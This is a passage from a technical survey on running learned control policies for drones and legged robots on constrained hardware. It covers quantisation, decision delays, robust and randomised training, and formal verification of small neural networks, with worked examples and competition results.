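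The policy was trained at 120 decisions a second, but the chip could make at most 5 a second in floating point. With 8-bit integers, it made 52.6 a second using a single scale for each layer's weights and 47.6 using a separate scale for each neuron. Separate scales were slightly slower but fitted the weights better, and the average error in walking speed was 4.5 millimetres per second instead of 4.8. The full-precision policy had an error of 1.3 millimetres per second at 120 decisions a second, a rate this chip cannot reach. The difference in error between the full-precision and integer versions therefore combines the effects of rounding and slower decisions.

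The decision rate the robot needed depended on its gait. It trotted at low speeds, used an intermediate gait at medium speeds and galloped at high speeds. The intermediate gait needed about 60 decisions a second to perform best, and the gallop needed about 85. At 48 a second, trotting kept the largest share of its training reward. Limiting the robot's speed might therefore make it more reliable without changing the network.

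The experiment used a real chip but a simulated robot, and the simulation paused while the chip computed. It therefore measured the effect of infrequent decisions but not of outdated observations. Because the researchers had no finished four-legged microrobot, they ran the 8-bit policy on an Arduino board mounted on a much larger robot, which walked over uneven ground at 60 decisions a second. They reported only qualitative observations from this test. It shows that the integer program can drive a physical robot, but not how well the policy would control a microrobot.

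### Networks that are small from the start

A network that is small enough may not need compression. The forty microcontroller networks of Cao and colleagues ran unquantised. They needed between 40 and 304 bytes of working memory, in addition to permanent storage for the program and parameters. At 100 decisions a second, the slowest used 2.6 per cent of the time available. Even the fastest took 10.1 microseconds on this chip, just over the ten-microsecond limit for link adaptation. Two of Kresse and Lampert's FPGA designs would meet that limit.

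Over 1,000 decisions, the standard deviation of the decision time also stayed below 25 nanoseconds, about three ticks of the processor's clock. The networks perform the same sequence of operations for every input, so an unusual observation takes no longer than a familiar one. The whole chip drew at most 1.04 milliwatts while running a policy, compared with 0.68 when idle.

These measurements describe the network running with no other demanding work on the processor. In the physical tests, Cao and colleagues used different computers, including a standard flight controller for the drone. The nanosecond figure excludes delays from sensors, radio links and motors, which can be much longer and less regular.

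### Acting on old information

Latency is the time between a sensor measurement and the moment the resulting command takes effect, and jitter is variation in that time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that many simulators omit latency, because their physics advances only after the policy returns an action. A real drone flying at 5 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay, so the command takes effect 10 centimetres past the position it was computed for.

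Delay can also make a good correction harmful. Suppose that a drone is 10 centimetres off its path and each step removes 80 per cent of the error. Without delay, the error falls to 2 centimetres and then to 0.4. If the correction instead relies on the error from two steps earlier, the rule becomes

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 0.8 · eₜ₋₂

Starting from a steady error of 10 centimetres, the next errors are 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5. The drone swings further from the path each time. With this delay, the swings die out only if each correction is below about 62 per cent of the measured error. A policy trained without delay may have learned stronger corrections. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) warns of these growing oscillations, and its training simulation includes delays measured on the real drone.

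Delay also hides part of the state. If a command takes effect after k steps, the next movement depends on commands the policy has already sent. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) therefore adds the last k commands to the state. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing policies, simulates late observations, late actions and irregular intervals between decisions as separate kinds of delay.

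A longer delay also lowers the maximum speed at which a machine can avoid obstacles. If a drone can see 5 metres ahead and needs 0.45 seconds to swerve, it can fly at up to 10 metres per second with a delay of 0.05 seconds, but only 6.7 metres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) calculates a more detailed limit from the sensing range, the sensor's latency and the processing time.

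*Homeward* (2026) reports that the success rates of several robot-arm policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points in simulation when the policies received images and joint positions that were a quarter of a second old. These policies plan several movements at once, so a plan based on an old position repeated movements that the arm had already made.

### Missed deadlines and shared processors

A control program also needs a rule for decisions that are not ready in time. Often it repeats the last command. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a large driving model called ORION in simulation, where it completed 97 per cent of its routes when it had no deadline. ORION needed about 1.02 seconds per decision, so when the deadline was set at 0.5 seconds, it missed all 36,000 deadlines and the car never left the start on any of thirty routes. Because the car also had no collisions, it would have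 scored perfectly on a test that counted only collisions. Repeating the last command is more dangerous on a drone, which may keep tilting or climbing.

Other programs on the same processor can cause missed deadlines. *Offload or Overload* (2026) describes a robot policy that shared a graphics processor with a mapping program. The policy's decision time rose by 75 per cent when the two took turns and by 230 per cent when they ran together without limits.

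Median decision times can hide missed deadlines. In *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026), sharing the graphics processor of a small embedded computer barely changed the median time, but 10 to 32 per cent of computations missed their deadlines. A power-saving program that chose the processor speed without considering memory speed missed 25 to 28 per cent of tight deadlines, but at most 0.9 per cent once it took memory speed into account. Engineers therefore need to time the policy on the actual device, with its other programs running and its power settings in place, and look at the slowest decisions.

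A system may meet every computing deadline and still be unsafe. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that finishes each computation on time but detects an obstacle too late to brake safely.

### Checking the version that will run

Engineers can compare a quantised policy with the original before deploying it. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a method that gives both versions the same recorded observations and averages the differences between their actions. It then uses other quantised versions, whose success rates are known, to predict the loss in task success. This is quick, but the recordings may not include shifted conditions, and an average can hide a few large differences.

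The few large differences between a quantised policy and its full-precision original can matter most. Ruan and colleagues used the full-precision GR00T policy's action wherever it differed strongly from the quantised policy's, and success under changed conditions rose from 66.4 to 73.8 per cent. Substituting the full-precision actions where the two policies nearly agreed left success at 66.2 per cent. The largest differences on unusual observations are therefore a better warning than the average difference on familiar ones.

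*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) checked its 8-bit drone policy more thoroughly. The policy succeeded about as often as the original in two simulators, and the final program produced the same actions as the reference version on images recorded in flight. The policy makes only 13.3 decisions a second, and between decisions a conventional controller adjusts the drone 500 times a second.

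Compression is most likely to reduce reliability when engineers apply it after training, choose number ranges from normal data and test only in normal conditions. It can improve reliability when the full-precision network is too slow for the machine, as on the microrobot's chip. Small networks also have regular timing and leave processor capacity spare, but they can be too small for the task. Some of the smallest quadrotor networks of Cao and colleagues failed the safety check, and the HalfCheetah policy needed all 256 neurons per layer. Engineers have to repeat the tests and proofs on whichever version they choose.

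## Training policies to tolerate change

Engineers can prepare a policy for a worn motor or a heavy payload by training it in simulation on many versions of both. The extra work mostly happens during training, so the finished network often needs no more computation on the device. The changes the policy can tolerate depend on which conditions the designer varied and whether they trained it for good average performance or acceptable worst-case performance.

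### Random masses, frictions and delays

Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings at the start of each training episode. The settings ξ may include mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delay, and the designer chooses the distribution μ from which they come. If J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under settings ξ, training looks for the policy that maximises the average

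E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from μ

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, credit Tobin and colleagues with introducing visual domain randomisation in 2017, when they trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and their robot pushed real objects without further training. Khosravi and colleagues also randomise the simulated cells in which they train policies for base stations.

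In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of varying a racing drone's parameters during training. They estimated the parameters of a drone with 3-inch propellers from manual flights, then trained one policy on those exact values and others on values that varied by up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include a drone with 5-inch propellers. Each policy ran 1,000 times a second on the drone's microcontroller and was tested in three 12-second flights round a figure-of-eight course. The table shows the results for the 3-inch drone.

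| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality | Average real speed, metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5–6.6 |
| 10 per cent | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 |
| 20 per cent | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5–6.6 |
| 30 per cent | 41 | 37 | 6.3–6.4 |
| Both drones | 42 | 31 | 6.3–6.4 |

A policy trained without variation in the simulated drone flew excellently in simulation but failed almost immediately on the real drone. Varying the simulated drone by 10 per cent during training fixed most of the problem, and more variation only slowed the drone down. According to Eschmann and colleagues, this slowdown occurs because a policy without memory cannot identify which drone it is flying. In any state that is dangerous for some of the training drones, it has to take the action that saves those drones, even if the current one could safely carry on.

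Wide variation also leaves less training experience for each condition. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares four levels of randomisation and finds that the best one depends on the task and the algorithm. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the machine's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

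### Planning for the worst case

Because a good average can hide rare failures, robust optimisation judges each policy by its worst result over an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every transition model P that the designer considers possible:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

Here R(π, P) is the expected discounted return when the system follows P. A decision problem with such a set is a robust Markov decision process, an idea that *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits to two papers from 2005. The formula describes a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks the model that gives it the lowest return.

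Suppose that a drone can fly a fast lap, fly a slow lap or land at once, with these returns:

| | New motor | Worn motor | Failing motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lap | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Slow lap | 70 | 60 | 5 |
| Land at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If 89 per cent of training flights have new motors, 10 per cent worn ones and 1 per cent failing ones, the fast lap has the best average, 91. With only new and worn motors in the uncertainty set, the max-min rule picks the slow lap, which never earns less than 60. If failing motors are added to the set, the rule picks landing, even when the drone's motors are new. The rule ignores how unlikely a failing motor is, so a large set produces overly cautious policies.

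A common simplification can make robust policies even more cautious. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that efficient algorithms exist when the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that the opponent can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of the other states. The opponent can then pick a motor that is weak whenever the drone climbs and too strong whenever it descends, although no real motor behaves like that.

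The best robust policy may also need to choose actions at random. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, a policy that always takes the same action may never reach the good state, but one that chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss reaches it half the time, whatever p is. Engineers who remove the randomness before deployment can lose that protection.

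Neural policies for complicated machines usually rely on approximations, and He and Xu describe two from 2017. EPOpt trains the policy on the fraction of simulated models where it performs worst, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second network to apply forces that destabilise the robot. He and Xu conclude that the resulting caution is worthwhile when the conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

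### Working out the conditions in flight

A policy that can tell which drone it is flying can adjust its commands to that drone instead of treating every drone as the weakest. Suppose it commands 12 newtons of thrust. A 1-kilogram drone accelerates upwards at 12 / 1 − 9.8 = 2.2 metres per second squared, but a 1.2-kilogram drone accelerates at only 12 / 1.2 − 9.8 = 0.2. A 1-kilogram drone whose worn motors deliver 10 of the 12 newtons also accelerates at 0.2. The policy doesn't need to distinguish wear from weight, which it cannot do, because both require the same increase in commanded thrust. Eschmann and colleagues likewise argue that their network has to infer only combinations such as the ratio of thrust to weight.

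One small network was trained to replace 1,000 specialised drone networks by copying whichever of them belonged to the drone it was flying. It did not receive the drone's parameters, so it had to infer what mattered from its recent observations and commands. Rapid motor adaptation, a method from 2021, uses a separate module to estimate a compact description of the conditions from recent states. According to He and Xu, it adapted within a fraction of a second on a real four-legged robot. As with the drone network, the weights stay fixed during use, and only the estimate changes.

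*Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) reports hardware tests on a drone whose centre of mass shifts as its arm extends. A policy that used a history of recent measurements and rotor commands had an average hover error of 3.17 centimetres, compared with 15.55 for PID, a conventional controller that reacts to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. Each decision took 1.7 of the 10 milliseconds available. The flights do not show how much the history contributed, because the policy also received the arm's joint positions and no learned policy without memory was flown for comparison.

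Ferede and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding up to three past states or actions to their racing policy's inputs. Supplying the drone's true parameters didn't help either, which suggests the problem was the training rather than the added history. They propose that longer training or different settings might help.

Adaptation has its own drawbacks. The drone has to move before its response provides any information, and after a sudden change the policy briefly acts on an outdated estimate. Testing is also harder, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what is stored in the network's memory.

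### Penalising unsafe proposals

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, build a safety rule into training. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The rule limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

With α at 2 per second and the obstacle half a metre away, the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.5, the simulator carries out 1 instead. The policy also loses reward, 0.5 for exceeding the limit and 1 − exp(−0.5² / 0.5²) = 0.63 for the difference between the proposed and corrected speeds, before a weighting factor is applied. The correction prevents the collision, and the penalty trains the policy to propose speeds that don't need correcting.

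To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues trained policies with both, one or neither to steer a simulated point past obstacles. The table gives percentage success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter still active in use | No filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9 |
| Correction only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4 |

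The policy trained with correction alone did worse without its filter than the one with no safety training. It had never encountered the results of its unsafe proposals. The penalty accounts for almost all of the benefit when the motion is undisturbed, but with random disturbances the combined method succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts, compared with 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone. Even for the combined method, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000.

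The researchers then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter to save onboard computation. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, including 30-centimetre steps on which it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the safety method. The researchers published no failure rate for these demonstrations, and the simulated results suggest that a policy can lose much of its safety margin when the filter is removed.

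### Training on whole sets of readings

Adding random noise during training exposes a policy to a few wrong readings at a time. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains simultaneously on all readings within a distance ε of the recorded one. The method represents these readings as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move a limited distance. A network's linear layers turn one zonotope exactly into another. At each nonlinear function, the method encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope, so the final set contains every action the network could take for those readings and usually some that it could not.

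Training then rewards a good central action and penalises the width of the set. With a single output, one version of the method maximises

estimated return of the central action − (η / ε) · ln(width of the action set)

where η sets the importance of robustness. Take two networks that both output 1 when two sensors read 1. One computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the other 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. If each reading may be wrong by 0.1, the output of 3x₁ − 2x₂ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and that of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ only from 0.9 to 1.1. The penalty favours the narrower range. Narrow sets also make proofs easier, because less of the enclosing set consists of actions that cannot occur.

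Wendl and colleagues used set-based training on small simulated tasks, including a quadrotor moving up and down, a pendulum and navigation around an obstacle. They could formally verify the resulting policies for perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard training. Adversarial training, which searches for individual harmful readings, protected policies against the kind of attack used in training but did not improve the provable worst case. Four verification programs succeeded on the set-based navigation policy, but only two of them succeeded on the standard one. The faster of the two took 130 seconds, compared with 21 for the set-based policy.

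For the quadrotor, training took between 1.8 and 5 times as long as usual, depending on the version of the method. The most robust policy also climbed more slowly. The guarantees assume a known model of the physical system and errors that stay within ε. A worn motor breaks the assumption about the model, even if the sensors are accurate.

### When the real change lies outside the range

All these methods depend on the designer anticipating the change. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) states that a policy trained with domain randomisation will work if the random settings cover those of the real system, but that there is no clear guidance on how to choose them.

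Sometimes the variation a designer chooses for training is good enough. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, generated 1,000 random pieces of mountain-bike trail, with roots, rocks, drops and curves, to train racing policies. Their robot rode all sections of a real kilometre-long trail at an average of 3.26 metres per second. Ferede and colleagues' general policy flew both of their drones, but their policies specialised for one drone crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of simulated flights on the other, whose parameters lay outside even the 30 per cent range.

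Training on ranges that cover a drone's measured parameters does not guarantee good results either. The general policy's ranges included every value the researchers had estimated for the 3-inch drone, but it passed only 31 gates on the real drone, compared with 42 in simulation. The count stayed at 31 as the battery drained, so low charge cannot explain the loss. The cause is probably something the simulator modeled badly or left out.

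The hardware results are worse for safety limits. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies under random settings to maximise reward while keeping the average cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. The policies met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on a physical model race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. One reason is that the budget applied to the average. If nine simulated cars each have a cost of 2 and a tenth has a cost of 30, the average is 4.8, which meets a budget of 5 even though one car's cost is six times the budget.

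SPiDR, their alternative, simulates each step under several random settings and adds a cost wherever the predicted next states disagree. The policy learns to avoid situations whose outcome depends heavily on unknown properties. It stayed within the budget on both robots. On the race car it earned more reward than the ordinary randomised policy, because that policy often overshot its target. RAMU, an earlier robust method run with its default settings, followed commands in 12 per cent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. The tests were small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

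Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect warning of error. If they all omit the play in a gearbox, for example, they may all make the same wrong prediction. SPiDR stayed within its safety limits in a simulated race that included effects missing from training, but its proof of safety still requires a bound on the mismatch between simulation and reality.

Randomising a simulator's parameters over wider ranges cannot add a physical mechanism that the simulator leaves out. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues could not get a four-legged robot to walk in 2018 by randomising its dynamics alone. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised what remained uncertain. A year later, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations for another four-legged robot with a network trained to predict the motors' behaviour. Policies trained in that simulator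 worked on the real robot without further training, and could get it up after a fall.

Danesh and colleagues propose checking the range of random settings against a small set of recordings from the real system before deployment. They train several networks to estimate the policy's return, so that the estimates agree under familiar settings and differ under unfamiliar ones. If the estimates differ too much on the real recordings, the engineer widens the range and trains again. If the estimates never agree, either the settings or the recordings are unsuitable. The check can only cover conditions someone has already recorded, so it can't account for a motor that wears out after deployment.

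## Proving what the network does on a range of inputs

Varied training makes failures rarer, but it exposes a policy only to the conditions the simulator samples. A proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that no simulation produced. The most mature proof methods analyze one decision of the frozen network at a time, without modeling the physical system. They run on a large computer before deployment, so they use none of the device's memory or computing time.

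### Safe and unsafe outputs

An engineer who wants such a proof chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. For a robot near a wall, X might contain all distance readings within 2 centimetres of the true value, and Y all commands that steer towards the wall. If f is the function that the network computes, the specification is

f(x) lies outside Y, for every x in X

One input in X whose output lies in Y is a counterexample, and it refutes the specification.

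The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and picks one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one specification that ACAS Xu's engineers wrote. X contains the situations in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Y contains the outputs that mean "clear of conflict".

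X usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, can instead enclose all the possible outputs in a larger set, called an over-approximation, as set-based training does. If this set does not overlap Y, the network is safe on X. If the whole set lies inside Y, every input in X is a counterexample, and Marzari and colleagues use this test to establish a violation. If the set only partly overlaps Y, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

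### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two rectified linear units:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose y is a braking command that must never fall below 0.05 while x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.4. Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one operation at a time. The table shows the results for the whole range and its two halves.

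| | x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 | x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 | x₁ from 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| y | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

On the whole range, the intervals show only that y is at least 0, which is too weak to prove the specification. The calculation subtracts the largest value of one unit from the smallest value of the other, but these occur at different inputs. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ needs x₁ to be 0.5, while the largest value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 needs it to be 0.7. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.6 removes most of this mismatch. Both halves then give y ≥ 0.1, which proves the specification. This bound is exact because y equals 0.1 when x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.4.

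This procedure of bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. The verifier further splits any part of the range that remains undecided, and the search ends with a counterexample if a trial input breaks the specification.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs, so it often needs fewer splits. Write z for x₁ + x₂ − 1, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Over that interval, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, 0.25z + 0.075. The other unit always receives a positive number, so it simply passes on x₁ − x₂. Substituting the line gives

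y ≥ x₁ − x₂ − 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.075 = 0.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.175

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, which is just enough to prove the specification without a split. When a unit needs a lower bound instead, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the better verifiers adjust α to get the tightest result.

Constraint solving splits the problem into cases. When x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which cannot fall below 0.1. When the sum is larger, y simplifies to 1 − 2x₂, which cannot fall below 0.2. The network is linear within each case, and a computer can solve linear constraints quickly. But the number of cases can double with every unit. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical verifiers use bounds to rule out most cases early and split only on the units that remain undecided.

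### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and loses no points for running out of time. The scores on each benchmark are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended-track benchmarks, which fewer participants had voted for. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones for the July 2026 competition. The table shows regular-track scores for the seven tools that entered both years and for Vibecheck, the most successful newcomer.

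| Tool | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

α,β-CROWN won both times with linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It came within 3 per cent of the winner's score and received no penalty for a wrong answer.

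Several benchmarks come from control or from networks that run computer systems. The next table shows how many questions the three leading tools of 2026 decided, either by a proof or by a counterexample.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
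| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| NN4Sys | Looks up data, or chooses video quality for streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 |
| cersyve | Certifies the safety of nine kinds of control task | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Flies a simplified quadrotor, with a check on stability | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

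ACAS Xu questions once took up to several days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, tools had a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the leading ones answered many in about two seconds. Much of this success comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu specifications that hold, while the three leading tools proved all 139.

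A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. LSNC-ReLU is the smallest network in the table, yet PyRAT decided only a tenth of the questions about it. Both LSNC-ReLU and cersyve combine the controller with a model of the machine and a certificate, and their questions cover wide regions of the machine's states. LinearizeNN has hundreds of times more parameters than LSNC-ReLU, but each of its questions covers a limited region of only four inputs.

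Current verifiers can therefore handle policies small enough to fit on a microcontroller, at least for modest sets X. Memory makes verification harder because X would also have to cover every combination of remembered values that can arise in flight, and the quadrotor network remembers sixteen values. Large image networks remain difficult to verify even over small input ranges. On six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

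Verifiers can also have bugs. In 2026, 94 of NeuralSAT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a benchmark built around hard-to-find counterexamples. The competition usually catches a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's designers had mostly removed questions with known counterexamples, so the scores do not show whether all 200 proofs were sound. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

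### Accepting a small chance of error

Over-approximations become looser with every layer of a deep network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes PT-LiRPA, which tightens them by running the network on randomly sampled inputs. It uses the values inside the network to estimate narrower ranges for those values, then calculates linear bounds from the ranges.

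The gain can be large. Suppose interval propagation bounds a unit's input between −3 and 5. The straight line above the unit then exceeds its output by up to 1.88. If all the samples fall between −1 and 2, a line fitted to that range exceeds the output by at most 0.67.

The drawback is that some inputs may fall outside the sampled range, but statistics can limit how many. After 4,603 independent samples, we can be 99 per cent confident that at most one input in a thousand, drawn in the same way, would exceed the largest value seen. PT-LiRPA combines a statistical limit of this kind with a bound on the size of the error. It gave tighter results than other probabilistic methods and decided some cases that the ordinary formal methods had failed to decide.

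Marzari and colleagues say that PT-LiRPA, unlike some earlier approaches, does not assume a particular distribution of sensor noise. Its samples must still come from some distribution over X, and the inputs produced by a persistent fault may not follow that distribution. If a gyroscope's bias keeps the policy's inputs in one corner of X, every input could fall in a failure region that holds only a thousandth of the samples.

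Sampling without a statistical bound provides much weaker assurance. SobolBox searches near the highest and lowest outputs it can find and reports a specification as safe if it finds no violation. Its developers describe these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the strict rules, SobolBox gave 55 wrong answers in the 2025 competition.

### Rounding after the proof

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but processors round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating point, adding 0.3 to 16,777,216 changes nothing, because the format has too few digits to store the fraction. A contrived network could add 16,777,216 to its input and then subtract it again. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that inputs between 0.2 and 0.4 never produce an output below 0.2, but on the chip they all produce 0.

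Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make real verifiers give wrong results. For an already trained network and a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, their method efficiently found inputs that contradicted the verifier's results. They also constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong conclusions. They argue that a reliable verifier must account for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations.

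A verifier's own rounding can affect whether a proof succeeds. The linear bound in the hand calculation above is 0.175 − 0.125, exactly the required 0.05, but in 64-bit floating point the subtraction gives 0.04999999999999999 and the proof fails. That error is harmless, but rounding in the other direction can make a false specification pass. A careful verifier therefore rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor.

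Rounding also caused problems in the competition. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, violating the specification on one machine but meeting it on another. The 2026 rules specify the software used to check counterexamples. They also award points for a counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample cannot prove another tool wrong. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 questions and classified 16 specifications as false, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each classified 17 as false. The tools must therefore have given opposite answers to at least one question, yet no tool lost points. Most likely, an output was so close to the limit that rounding determined the answer.

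A safety margin can absorb small rounding errors. If a chip rounds only the inputs of the hand-checked network, to the nearest 1/128, each input changes by at most 0.004 and y by at most 0.008. The exact minimum of 0.1 leaves ample room for this change, but the linear bound of 0.05 leaves none. In a deep network, the errors pass through many layers, and the margin must cover their combined effect.

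The file the verifier reads may also differ from the program on the device. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on a translation of the network into ONNX, a standard format whose documentation does not define every operation precisely. The proof usually also leaves out the code that converts metres or degrees into the network's inputs. If that code uses the wrong scale, the proof may be correct but cover different physical situations from the ones intended.

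### Proofs for integer networks

A policy that stores its numbers in two or three bits can differ greatly from the full-precision original, so a margin for small errors is not enough. The verifier has to model the integer arithmetic, including clipping and overflow, or prove that the two versions stay close. The specification format introduced for the 2026 competition allows a single query to involve several networks. An engineer could use it to check whether the quantised policy's command stays within a set distance of the original's throughout X.

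A very small integer network can be checked by running it on every input in the range. With inputs rounded to the nearest 1/128, the ranges in the hand-worked example contain only 27 × 26 = 702 pairs of inputs, and the device itself can run them all. This soon becomes impractical with more inputs. The standard Hopper robot has eleven, and the smallest matching policy by Kresse and Lampert used six bits for each, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. At 0.2 microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 400,000 years.

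Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out how the difficulty of verification grows in the worst case. They distinguish linear specifications, such as y ≥ 0.05, from bit-vector specifications, which can refer to single bits, for example by requiring the last bit of an output to be 0. The table uses two standard classes of difficulty. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and researchers generally expect them to be harder than NP-complete problems.

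| Network and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full precision, with a fixed-point format given as part of the question | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
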